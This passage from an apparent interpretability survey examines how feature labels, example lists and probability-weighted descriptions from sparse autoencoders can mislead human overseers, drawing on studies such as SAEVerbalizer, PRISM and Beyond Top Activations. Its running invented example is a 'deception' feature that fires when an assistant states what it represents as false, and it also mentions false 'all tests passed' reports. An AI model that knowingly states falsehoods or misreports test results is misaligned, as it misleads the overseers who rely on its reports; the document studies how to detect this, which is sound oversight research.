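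*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) has the best examples of labels that are too narrow, drawn from Llama 3.1 and the public Llama Scope dictionaries. One feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fired on a photographer adjusting the exposure of a sunset shot. In an extreme case, a feature labelled as references to climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens. An overseer who searched for climate change would find this feature and then see it fire on nearly everything.

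Broad labels also make different features look alike. *SAEExplainer* compared pairs of features from a sample of 2,000 and examined the 10% of pairs whose directions were least similar. Of these, 15.9% had default labels that were among the most similar 10% in meaning, compared with about 10% if the labels were shuffled at random. Features that point in nearly opposite directions may be related in meaning, which could explain some of the excess, but the figure fell to 3.7% with labels from the paper's own system.

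Ronge and colleagues found the same problem in a small test of five coffee-related features from one layer. They chose ten terms that fit each feature's label especially well, such as "WiFi" for cafés and coffee culture. Only two of the five lists activated their intended feature more strongly than the other features. An overseer who chose between these features by label would often pick the wrong one.

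### Letters mistaken for meanings

The coffins in the paper's title come from a feature labelled "references to coffee". The feature fires on the letters "coff", so it responds to "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". When the researchers forced its value far down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The change had suppressed only the spelling, and the idea of a coffin was still available to the model. A feature labelled as about Morocco similarly fired on "morsel" and "morals".

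This error is easy to make because "coffee" is far more common than "coffin" in ordinary text. A set of strong firings will probably fit both the drink and the letters "coff", and an explainer will tend to choose the drink. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example, in which a feature was labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" although its strongest firings were consistently on the word "forever".

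An imprecise label does little harm to an overseer browsing for features related to coffee, but it matters more to one trying to detect lies. If a "deception" feature actually fires on the word "deceive" and related words, it would fire on a company's honesty policy and fail to fire on almost every lie, since liars rarely use those words.

Ronge and colleagues chose their cases to show what can go wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. They also found labels that worked. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on the right words in English, German and Japanese, and raising its value made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. But three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee" and fired on different parts of the same text, so a label that is accurate for one feature may not be accurate for another.

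### Labels that hold mainly in English

A label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't specify a language, so a reader will assume that the feature works in all of them. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this assumption with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other letter by letter, which changes the script but keeps the language, wording and meaning the same.

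Karne used Gemma 3 27B and labels from Neuronpedia. The study kept features that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and that had labels describing a meaning rather than a spelling or a language. It then measured how often each feature failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence. Layer 16 is fairly early in the model and layer 53 is late.

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
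|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian 30.1% of the time on average across the two scripts, about four times as often as reworded English. They missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, although the sentences were otherwise identical. Labels from a different language model gave almost the same ratio. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of the web pages in a large public crawl, and most Serbian is written in Latin script, so the features did worst on the forms the model had probably seen least.

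The comparison between scripts is the most reliable part of the study. Karne describes the differences between languages as upper bounds, because choosing features that fire in English and Russian favors those two languages. The study also recorded firing only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that fired on the Serbian word for "disease" halfway through and then stopped would count as a miss, but an auditor looking at the whole sentence would see it fire.

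Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described their features' strongest examples. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that wasn't about the labelled concept. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Many of the failures in Serbian therefore seem to involve labels that were already incomplete in English.

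Under either explanation, if a "deception" feature has been tested only on English text, an auditor can take little reassurance when it doesn't activate on a conversation in Serbian.

### How often labels are wrong

There is no general error rate for these labels, and the available figures differ widely. *SAEVerbalizer* reports a manual check of 200 random features from a dictionary of about 262,000 for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern, so no short phrase could have described them well. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the other 45. This means 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. Given the sample size, the share across the whole dictionary is probably between 8% and 17%.

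This is much worse than Karne's 92%, but the two checks looked at different features. Karne's came from smaller dictionaries and had already passed a test of responding to the same sentence in two languages, and Karne accepted labels that were only partly right. The worse result is a rough guide to features picked at random, but an overseer can reasonably trust a label more when its feature has already passed some test, as Karne's had.

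Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found bad labels incidentally in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models to describe features, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers, and had another model grade the descriptions. They then examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero. In 43.5% of these cases the original label was ambiguous or wrong, and in another 11% the grader had made a mistake. One feature fired on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The trained model correctly described it as marking contrasts, but scored zero because Neuronpedia's label was about computational and algorithmic processes.

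Li and colleagues looked only at cases where the trained model and the label disagreed completely. Bad labels should be more common in those cases, so the 43.5% figure doesn't apply to labels in general. The finding does show that disagreement between two explainers is a good reason to look at the feature itself, since the established label is often wrong.

### What people can do with a label

Labels still help people. The table gives the full results of *SAEExplainer*'s human test, in which people chose between a text that makes the feature fire and a similar text. Random guessing would get 25 of 50 right.

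| Source of the label | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 |
| Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Neuronpedia labels written by Claude | 40.67 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 43.67 |

If the annotators guessed whenever a label didn't help, the default labels helped them answer about a quarter of the questions and the best labels about three-quarters, even though the two kinds of label would look much the same on a screen. The top two average scores, 43.67 and 40.67, differ by only nine of the three annotators' 150 answers, which could easily be chance.

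The paper reports no confidence ratings, so the test can't show whether people could tell good labels from bad ones. Annotators may have felt as sure with the default labels as with the best ones, which would mean they overtrusted the default labels. They also had to choose one of the two texts every time, whereas an overseer can decide that a label is too vague to use.

The best argument for labels is that they are the quickest format to read and search. An overseer can search 262,000 labels for "deception" and get a list short enough to check by hand. Ronge and colleagues used this kind of search to find more than 150 features mentioning coffee across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1, then showed that some of the labels were wrong. Even if only 11.5% of the labels on a list of forty were accurate, an auditor could find those four or five in an afternoon, whereas checking the whole dictionary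 would take years. A search will miss features whose labels use other words, so an empty result is weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

Despite their criticism, Huang and colleagues accept that labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses. This seems right to me, because a wrong label does little harm if the next step is to test it, though it can do a lot if it goes straight into an audit report.

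### Wording a label to match the evidence

A careful label describes what the feature does. "Fires on text about lying" is only a few words longer than "Deception", and it gives readers less reason to conclude that the model is lying. Words such as "causes", "wants" or "tries to" belong in a label only if someone has tested the claim they make, and changing a feature's value can at most support "causes".

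The label should also be as specific as the evidence. If every strong firing is on one word, the label should quote that word. Under *SAEVerbalizer*'s instructions for grading labels, a feature that fires on a digit just before closing parentheses is not a "closing parenthesis" feature. *SAEVerbalizer* also gives low marks to phrases like "important words" and to lists of unrelated terms. A feature that does have several meanings needs more than one description.

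| Original label | Wording closer to the evidence |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Fires on the letters "coff", as in "coffee" and "coffin" |
| Lasting, enduring, eternal states | Fires most strongly on the word "forever" |
| References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Fires on the word "exposure", including in photography |
| Deception (invented) | Fires on English text about lying or fraud, mostly in stories; other languages untested |

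The last row names the language and the main kind of text because a reader can't infer either from the word "deception". Labels should also be precise about boundaries. Huang and colleagues point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" is unclear about whether 2000 and 2003 count. When the examples have nothing in common, the explainer should be allowed to write "no clear pattern found", which would have been the right label for most of the 200 features in *SAEVerbalizer*'s sample.

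Longer labels are slower to scan, but a website can let people search for "deception" and still show them the fuller wording. It isn't known whether that wording would improve calibration. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest it might, since people judged a model's answers more accurately when its expressions of doubt matched its internal confidence. If every label carried the same cautious phrase, though, readers couldn't use the wording to tell a well-tested label from a guess.

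## Listing examples of when a feature fires

An example list shows an overseer some of the passages that make a feature fire, and the overseer has to work out what they have in common. An overseer who sees that a feature fires on both "coffin" and "coffee shop" can reject the label "references to coffee" without running a test. But a feature may fire thousands of times, and whoever builds the list chooses the few examples that the overseer sees.

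### Choosing the passages

The simplest method is to run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly the feature fires, and show the top ten or twenty. Another is to sample passages across the whole range of strengths. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, does this when it tests descriptions of features. It ranks a feature's firings by strength, takes passages from different tenths of the ranking, and adds twenty random passages where the feature doesn't fire.

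The fewer passages a list contains, the more likely it is to miss a rare pattern. With random sampling, a list needs 19 passages to have a 95% chance of including a pattern that accounts for 15% of firings. For a pattern that accounts for 1%, it needs about 300, which is more than most people would read. Readers therefore can't conclude from a short list that a feature has no rare meanings.

The passages also have to be long enough to show why the feature fired. A common length is 32 tokens, or about 25 words, which is enough to recognise a feature for coffee. But if a feature for false reports fires on "all tests passed", the evidence that the tests failed or never ran may be in a log several hundred tokens earlier. Without the log, the overseer can't tell the false report from an honest one and may conclude that the feature is about software testing.

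Highlighting the tokens on which the feature fires makes some patterns much easier to see. If "coff" is highlighted in both "coffee" and "coffin", the reader will probably notice the shared spelling. Without the highlighting, they have to search the whole passage for a theme. Highlights can also mislead, because a model's activations at one token depend on everything before it. For example, a feature that responds to false sentences might fire only on the full stop at the end.

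### Ten stories about liars

Suppose the invented "deception" feature fires most strongly on fiction, where the narrator often makes the lie obvious. The table divides 1,000 sampled firings of the feature into five equal groups by strength.

| Strength of firing | Character lies in a story | Legal or news text about fraud | Assistant states what it represents as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 200 | 190 | 10 | 0 |
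| Next 200 | 150 | 45 | 5 |
| Middle 200 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Next 200 | 70 | 85 | 45 |
| Weakest 200 | 40 | 90 | 70 |

The ten strongest firings could easily all come from stories. An overseer who saw ten fictional liars would decide that the feature tracks a kind of plot and stop investigating. All ten would be real firings, but none would be among the 150 that matter most to an auditor. A random sample of four passages from each group would include at least one of those 150 about 97% of the time.

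A small difference in strength is enough to cause this. Suppose a feature has two equally common meanings, A and B, whose strengths follow bell curves with the same spread, and A's average is one standard deviation higher. Now look only at firings more than three standard deviations above A's average. If $Z$ is a standard normal variable, the ratio of A to B among them is

$$\frac{P(Z>3)}{P(Z>4)} \approx \frac{0.00135}{0.00003} \approx 43$$

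About 98% of these firings are A, so ten chosen at random would all be A roughly four times in five. The feature would then appear to have a single meaning, although half of all its firings mean something else. Collecting more text makes this mistake more likely, because the top ten examples then have even higher activations.

### Near misses and ordinary text

A list of passages where a feature fires can't show which similar passages it would not fire on. Ten passages about fictional liars fit "characters who lie", "characters with secrets" and "dialogue in crime novels", and an eleventh would probably fit all three. A near miss, meaning a similar passage where the feature doesn't fire, can separate these descriptions. For example, if the feature doesn't fire when a detective in a crime novel questions an honest witness, "dialogue in crime novels" is the wrong description.

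Researchers can find near misses by searching for text that resembles the passages where a feature fires but doesn't activate it, or they can edit one of those passages and run the model again. Editing gives a clearer comparison because the rest of the passage stays the same. For example, researchers could replace "hiding his muddy boots" with "hanging up his clean coat" in the sentence '"I was home all night," said Marcus, hiding his muddy boots.'

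Random passages where the feature doesn't fire show how common a theme is in ordinary text. If seven of ten firing passages mention money, the reader needs to know whether two or six of ten random passages do too. But random passages are usually so different from the firing ones that they reveal little about where the feature stops firing.

Tests of explanations often include near misses. The test in *SAEExplainer* does, but its annotators saw them only as test questions, not as part of the explanation. Nobody seems to have measured whether adding near misses to a feature's page makes readers' confidence more accurate.

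### Checking descriptions against weaker firings

People who rate descriptions using only the strongest examples can be misled in the same way. "A character lies in a story" fits 95% of the invented feature's strongest 200 firings but only 55% of all 1,000. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*, proposed rating descriptions over the full range of activity instead. They worked with neurons in vision models, and used the correlation between a neuron's activation $a_i$ on each image $i$ and a number $c_i$ for whether the described concept appears in it:

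$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $D$ is the full set of images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. A description scores well only if the neuron fires strongly on images that contain the concept and weakly on those that don't.

The computer already has every $a_i$, but people have to supply $c_i$. Having three people check every image for a single description would cost about $600. Checking a small random sample doesn't work well, because most concepts are rare and the sample may contain no examples. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling. An image-recognition model first estimates which images contain the concept. The method then chooses images more often if the product inside the sum is probably large, and corrects for this by giving each chosen image a weight of $p_i/q_i$, where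 $p_i$ is its chance of selection in a uniform sample and $q_i$ is its actual chance. This needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling for similar accuracy.

The raters, who were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, also made mistakes about 13% of the time. That is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard, one rater would correctly mark about 87 of them and wrongly mark almost 1,300 others. Taking a majority vote helps less than one might expect. Suppose two of three raters see a lizard in an image, and lizards appear in 1% of images. With an error rate of $\eta = 0.13$, Bayes' rule gives

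$$P(\text{lizard}) = \frac{0.01\,(1-\eta)^2\eta}{0.01\,(1-\eta)^2\eta + 0.99\,\eta^2(1-\eta)} \approx 0.06$$

A majority vote would record a lizard as present when it probably isn't. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used the calculated probability as $c_i$, and estimated that this cut the ratings needed by another factor of five. The final version of *Beyond Top Activations* gives a smaller total reduction in cost of about 40 times, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

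*Beyond Top Activations* found that even the best method for writing descriptions reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those methods focused on the strongest inputs, which made the descriptions too specific. The study tested descriptions of single neurons, so descriptions of SAE features may do better.

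Importance sampling can show raters mostly strong firings because the weights later restore the true proportions. A web page of top examples has no such weights, so readers have to guess how typical the passages are. Labeling one group "strongest 20% of firings" and another "weakest 20%" would give them some of the missing information.

### Can people predict firings from examples?

In the study that found natural images more helpful than artificial ones, Borowski and colleagues introduced a widely used test. Participants see some images that strongly activate a neuron and some that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues varied the test by asking people how covering part of an image would change a neuron's activity. Artificial images again had little advantage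 over natural ones. In 2023 they compared nine models and concluded that larger models were no easier to interpret.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of test in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* to compare neurons with features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, rewrites activations as a sum of learned directions. They recruited 481 people for three experiments. Each person did 40 trials and saw nine strongly activating images and nine contrasting ones in each trial.

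| Model | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any that barely activate it | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary features in all three experiments. The researchers added the matched version because people could often answer by elimination. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, a participant could reject the new image with a monkey without knowing what the neuron responds to. In the matched version, the contrasting images came from similar categories to the strongly activating ones wherever possible, much like near misses.

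With matching, the gap between neurons and dictionary features in ResNet50 grew from 4.7 points to 8.9. Given the reported margins of error, this increase is unlikely to be due to chance, although different people took part in each experiment. This is some of the best available evidence for using near misses, since it suggests that they help people do well with coherent features without making incoherent ones look better. The evidence is indirect because the experiments used images rather than text and didn't measure people's confidence.

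The test drew each neuron's strongly activating examples from its top 150 images, so a neuron could score high and still do something quite different at lower strengths. The dictionary features were also limited, because the researchers derived each one from the images that most activated a particular neuron instead of building one dictionary for the whole layer.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed how much elimination can inflate the scores. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which contained almost no information about it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. An overseer who sees accuracy of about 80% on such a test should compare it with these figures, not with 50%.

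The same researchers then designed a test that participants could not answer by ruling out a second image. Participants saw nine images that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it fired. They then either clicked where they thought it would fire in a new image or described the feature and rated their confidence. The analysis included 377 people and SAE features from six vision models. Features that fired on small, well-defined regions were easier to understand than those that fired across most of an image.

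Examples can leave people similarly confident about features they understand to very different degrees. On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 at locating features from a model called ViT-B and 71 for DINOv2, the lowest of the six models. Descriptions of DINOv2's features also agreed with one another least. Yet people were slightly more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, at 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.61 for ViT-B. These are averages for whole models, so they don't show whether individual readers were more confident about the features they understood better.

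The closest experiment on text is by Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into words, as long as people can tell when it will fire. Their test shows five 32-token passages, four on which an SAE feature fires and one intruder on which it doesn't, with no label for the feature. The firing tokens are highlighted, and the intruder has random tokens highlighted so that it doesn't stand out.

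People found the intruder 64% of the time across 105 features from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy rose to 78% in the highest activation deciles, so a page of top examples makes features look clearer than they are over their full range.

The participants were the researchers themselves, who know far more about features than most readers. The intruders came from text that activated other features, so they were easier to spot than similar passages would have been. In Paulo and Belrose (2025), an earlier version of the paper, two human raters largely agreed on which features were easy (a correlation of 0.87 over 40 features), but each feature had only three to five questions.

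The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test and ranked the 105 features much as the people did (correlation 0.83). People generally scored higher, so the model wasn't relying on patterns that people couldn't see. This makes language models useful for estimating which example lists readers will understand. The test didn't measure trust, so it doesn't show that language models can predict how much readers will trust a list.

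Paulo and Belrose also used a version in which all five passages activated the feature but one came from a different decile of activation strength. The language model Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one out 51% of the time when it was a weak firing among four of the strongest. When it was a strong firing among four weak ones, the model succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The strongest firings evidently have something in common that the weakest often lack, so a reader who has seen only the strongest may not recognise the rest.

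*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a small study of vision SAEs, asked people to describe what a feature responded to and then predict how strongly it would fire in different parts of new images, on a scale from 0 to 2, rather than just choose between examples. Their score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Most people correctly identified the two features as "branches" and "water", but the average scores were only 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for a language model working from captions.

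Six of the 20 new images didn't activate the feature, and only 7 of 16 people recognised all or almost all of those six. These seven people had written more detailed descriptions than the others. With two features and so few people, this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that people can name a pattern without knowing its limits. It would be worth testing whether including a few non-firing images among the examples helps.

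### Similar cases in studies of AI advice

In research on AI advice, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that people made better decisions when shown examples of similar cases than when the information that most influenced the AI's prediction was highlighted. Highlighting didn't improve decisions. One task was to predict income from census data, and *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) later used the published results as a benchmark for whether AI models can stand in for people in such studies.

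The result is encouraging for example lists but doesn't apply to them directly. A similar past case has a known outcome, which can contradict the AI's prediction and give people a reason to doubt it. The passages on a feature's page are included only because the feature fired on them, so they can't contradict the claim that it fires. Near misses are closer to Chen's examples because they can show that a proposed meaning is wrong.

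The result on highlighting is even less relevant, because highlighting on a feature's page is a measurement of where the feature fired. In AI advice, highlighting marks what supposedly mattered to a prediction, and people may take it as a reason to accept the prediction. An overseer looking at a feature still has to work out what the highlighted tokens mean, and hiding the highlights would make that harder.

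### Reading time and patterns in noise

Twenty passages of 32 tokens contain about 480 words, which take roughly two minutes to read. That is reasonable for one feature, but reading the lists for forty search results would take well over an hour. Auditors may need longer passages to recognise a false statement, and those would take even longer to read. It therefore makes sense to read full lists only for features that might affect the audit's conclusions.

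More reading also doesn't guarantee a better answer, because people can find themes in passages that have nothing in common. Suppose a reader would notice any of 100 themes, such as money, travel or family, and each appears independently in a fifth of ordinary passages. In ten passages chosen at random, the chance that at least one theme fits six or more is

$$1-\bigl(1-P(X \ge 6)\bigr)^{100} \approx 1-(1-0.0064)^{100} \approx 47\%$$

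where $X$ is the number of passages that fit a given theme. Overseers will meet many lists like this, since most of the features in *SAEVerbalizer*'s manual check had no coherent pattern.

Requiring a theme to fit eight of the ten passages would reduce the chance of a false pattern to under 1%. But in a representative sample of the "deception" feature's firings, usually no theme would meet that requirement, because even the most common one, lies told in stories, accounts for only 55% of the firings.

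## Listing alternative meanings with probabilities

An accurate display of the invented "deception" feature needs three descriptions: a character lying in a story (55%), legal or news text about fraud (30%), and an assistant stating something it internally represents as false (15%). Listing all three shows the overseer the rare meaning, which a label or a short list of strong examples may omit. But the overseer then has to work out what each percentage is a percentage of.

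### Three meanings of "15%"

The 15% could be the share of sampled firings that fit the description (150 of 1,000), the chance that the description is correct, or the chance that it applies to the particular firing the overseer is looking at.

These can be very different numbers. Suppose the feature fires during an assistant's turn in a conversation. Story firings occur in assistant turns only 2% of the time, when a user has asked for fiction, and fraud firings 5% of the time. Firings on an assistant's false statements occur there 90% of the time, and the rest come from transcripts quoted elsewhere. By Bayes' rule,

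$$P(\text{false statement} \mid \text{assistant turn}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.90}{0.55 \times 0.02 + 0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.15 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.135}{0.161} \approx 84\%$$

Anywhere else, the same calculation gives 1.8%. The table shows the three kinds of number side by side. Its middle column contains guesses an auditor might make after reading some examples of each pattern.

| Description | Share of sampled firings | Chance the description is correct | Chance it applies to a firing in an assistant turn |
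|---|---|---|---|
| A character lies in a story | 55% | 95% | 7% |
| Legal or news text about fraud | 30% | 90% | 9% |
| An assistant states what it represents as false | 15% | 60% | 84% |

Overseers who see only "15%" beside the last description could misread the figure, even though it is accurate. One might decide that the assistant is probably not saying anything false. Another might take the number as doubt about the wording and ignore the description.

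The middle column adds up to more than 100% because a polysemantic feature can have several meanings at once, so all three descriptions may be correct. The probabilities of rival descriptions can't add up to more than 100%, because at most one of them can be true. For example, the same feature can't fire only on references to coffee and also fire on any word containing the letters "coff". A display should make clear whether its alternatives are several meanings or several guesses at one meaning.

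The auditor needs both of the last two columns to judge a particular firing. The last description may be wrong, because the assistants in those passages may have been confused. If it has only a 60% chance of being correct, the chance that this firing marks a knowingly false statement is about 0.84 × 0.60, or 50%.

The 84% figure also depends on which text was sampled. If people often ask the audited assistant for crime fiction, so that 20% of story firings occur in assistant turns, the figure falls to 52%. Strength matters too, because the feature usually fires weakly on assistants' false statements. If the rates for assistant turns are the same at every strength, a firing in an assistant turn is 92% likely to be a false statement if it is among the weakest fifth of firings, but is probably fiction if it is among the strongest fifth.

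### Grouping the firings and describing each group

The most direct way to find several meanings is to sort the firing passages into groups and describe each group separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that does this in three steps:

1. Run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the 1% with the highest average activation.
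2. Use another model to turn each excerpt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five groups with a standard clustering algorithm, k-means.
3. Ask a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to describe each group from its 20 strongest excerpts, with the most active words in brackets.

PRISM always makes five groups, so a feature with one meaning should get five similar descriptions. The method uses the average similarity between a feature's descriptions to measure how polysemantic it is. For one neuron that responds to units of time, nearly every description mentioned them. An overseer who didn't know the number of groups was fixed might still take five descriptions as evidence of five meanings.

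PRISM doesn't attach probabilities to its descriptions. Probabilities could be calculated from the group sizes, but they would be shares of the strongest excerpts, not of all firings. For the invented feature, the strongest fifth of firings would give 95%, 5% and 0% instead of 55%, 30% and 15%.

To test a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten passages that matched it, then compared the feature's activity on those passages and on 1,000 control passages. The score is the chance that a matching passage activates the feature more than a control passage does. They tested about 60 neurons or features in each model and compared the results with those for single descriptions from earlier methods.

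| Model and what was described | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column of scores makes PRISM look better than it is, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if all of them are guesses. In the paper's own check, when the researchers gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions belonging to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the single descriptions meant for those neurons. The fair comparison for GPT-2 XL is therefore 0.85 against 0.65, still a clear improvement.

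The results are much weaker for SAE features, which overseers are most likely to browse. Even the best of five descriptions did no better than a single one. The average of 0.43 for Gemma Scope is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, possibly because the paper's formula gives no credit for ties, which can occur when an SAE feature doesn't activate on either passage.

Descriptions also fit weak firings poorly. The best description scored 0.69 on excerpts from the bottom quarter of GPT-2 XL's activation range, hardly more than the 0.65 for descriptions of the wrong neurons. An auditor interested in the invented feature's false statements would be looking mostly at weak firings.

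In the paper's only test with a person, a co-author described the groups for six features without seeing Gemini's descriptions. The co-author's ratings of each feature's variety agreed closely with the automatic measure, but their descriptions sometimes differed from Gemini's. For one neuron, the co-author described "separation" and "encryption", while Gemini described recollection and personal experiences.

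PRISM takes about nine minutes per feature on one high-end graphics processor, so processing a dictionary of 262,144 features would take about four and a half years. It is more practical for a few dozen features that an overseer already has a reason to examine.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups phrases instead of passages. One language model drafts a broad explanation of a neuron's strongest firings, and another splits the draft into separate conditions. A clustering step merges conditions that mean the same thing. Another model then rewrites each description over about five rounds, using the description's score against the neuron's real activity as feedback. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer.

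Liu and colleagues found about five meanings per neuron in a Llama model and just over two in Gemma and Qwen models. Because the method groups phrases, it doesn't count the firings each meaning accounts for. The rewriting also can't add a meaning missing from the first draft.

Another way to separate meanings is to use a larger feature dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes a feature that mixes loosely related concepts, from a dictionary of about 4,000 features, and checks which features in a dictionary of about 131,000 fire on the same texts. One text was a question about whether "autobots" are stronger than "deceptions" (presumably Decepticons). It activated the mixed feature and the larger dictionary's feature for the Transformers franchise, but none of the other features used for comparison.

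Counting such matches would give a share for each meaning without using a language model to sort the passages. The descriptions would still need checking, because a matching feature can be broader than the meaning it stands for. For example, the larger dictionary's feature for "change" also fires on many texts that don't activate the mixed feature.

### Counting how often explainers agree

Researchers can also explain a feature many times and count how often each answer comes up. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) does this for vision models. The method picks the concept from a fixed list that best matches a neuron's activity on a set of images, then repeats the choice on random resamples of those images. From the counts, it builds a set of concepts with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, provided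 the right one is on the list.

The counts measure stability, meaning whether the answer stays the same when the data changes. Yan and colleagues distinguish this from faithfulness, meaning whether the answer correctly describes the neuron. Their example is a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly detects cloudy lungs but actually responds to markings added by a particular hospital. If most images of cloudy lungs in the data come from that hospital, "cloudy lungs" could be the top answer on every resample, and a display would then show 100% beside a wrong description.

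Rare meanings are also hard to measure. Suppose researchers judge how well a concept matches a neuron by an AUROC from $n$ images, and a fraction $\rho$ of the images contain the concept. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

For 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.05 if one in ten images contains the concept, but 0.43 if one in a thousand does. Guessing and a perfect match differ by only 0.5, so the guarantee is almost useless for the rarer concept.

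With language models as explainers, the main danger is that they share the same biases. Suppose five explainers each choose the better of two descriptions 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, a unanimous choice would be right 99% of the time, because $0.7^5$ is about 70 times as large as $0.3^5$. But suppose that for half of all features they are all swayed by the same thing, such as the same unrepresentative passages, and so give the same answer. A unanimous choice is then right only 74% of the time:

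$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.7^5}{0.5 \times (0.7 + 0.3) + 0.5 \times (0.7^5 + 0.3^5)} \approx 0.74$$

Explainers that are all shown "coffee" far more often than "coffin" would probably all label the feature as being about the drink. Giving each explainer different passages, including some where the feature fires weakly, would make their agreement more informative than adding more explainers would.

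### Checking the probabilities

Shares are the easiest of the three numbers to check. Researchers can sample new firings, have people assign each one to a description or to "none of these", and compare the resulting shares with the displayed ones. A share of 15% estimated from 1,000 firings is accurate to within about 2 points, while one estimated from 40 firings could be off by 11. The "none of these" answers show whether the three descriptions account for every firing, which they must if their shares add up to 100%.

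Researchers can check the probabilities assigned to descriptions by testing many descriptions on new passages. If only half of those rated about 75% likely to be correct pass, a display could show 50% instead for similar descriptions, although this correction might not hold for a different model or dictionary.

The chance that a description applies to a particular firing is the hardest to check, because the text alone doesn't show whether an assistant contradicted its own internal representation. Researchers would need to test the invented 84% on conversations where they had independent evidence of what the model represented.

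### People choosing among several possible answers

Nobody seems to have shown people several possible meanings for a model's feature, with probabilities, and measured whether their trust became better calibrated. In the closest experiments, people label images or short texts with the help of several suggestions from an AI. This is similar to deciding which of a feature's meanings applies to a single activation, but less like deciding what the feature responds to in general, where several answers may be correct.

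Some of these experiments use conformal prediction, a method for making a list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In a simple version, researchers take 99 images with known labels and record a score for each one, equal to 1 minus the probability that the AI gave the right label. They use the 95th smallest score, $\hat{q}$, as a cutoff. For a new image $x$, the list contains every label $y$ whose score is no higher than the cutoff:

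$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - \hat{p}_y(x) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the cutoff. The list is longer when the AI is less confident.

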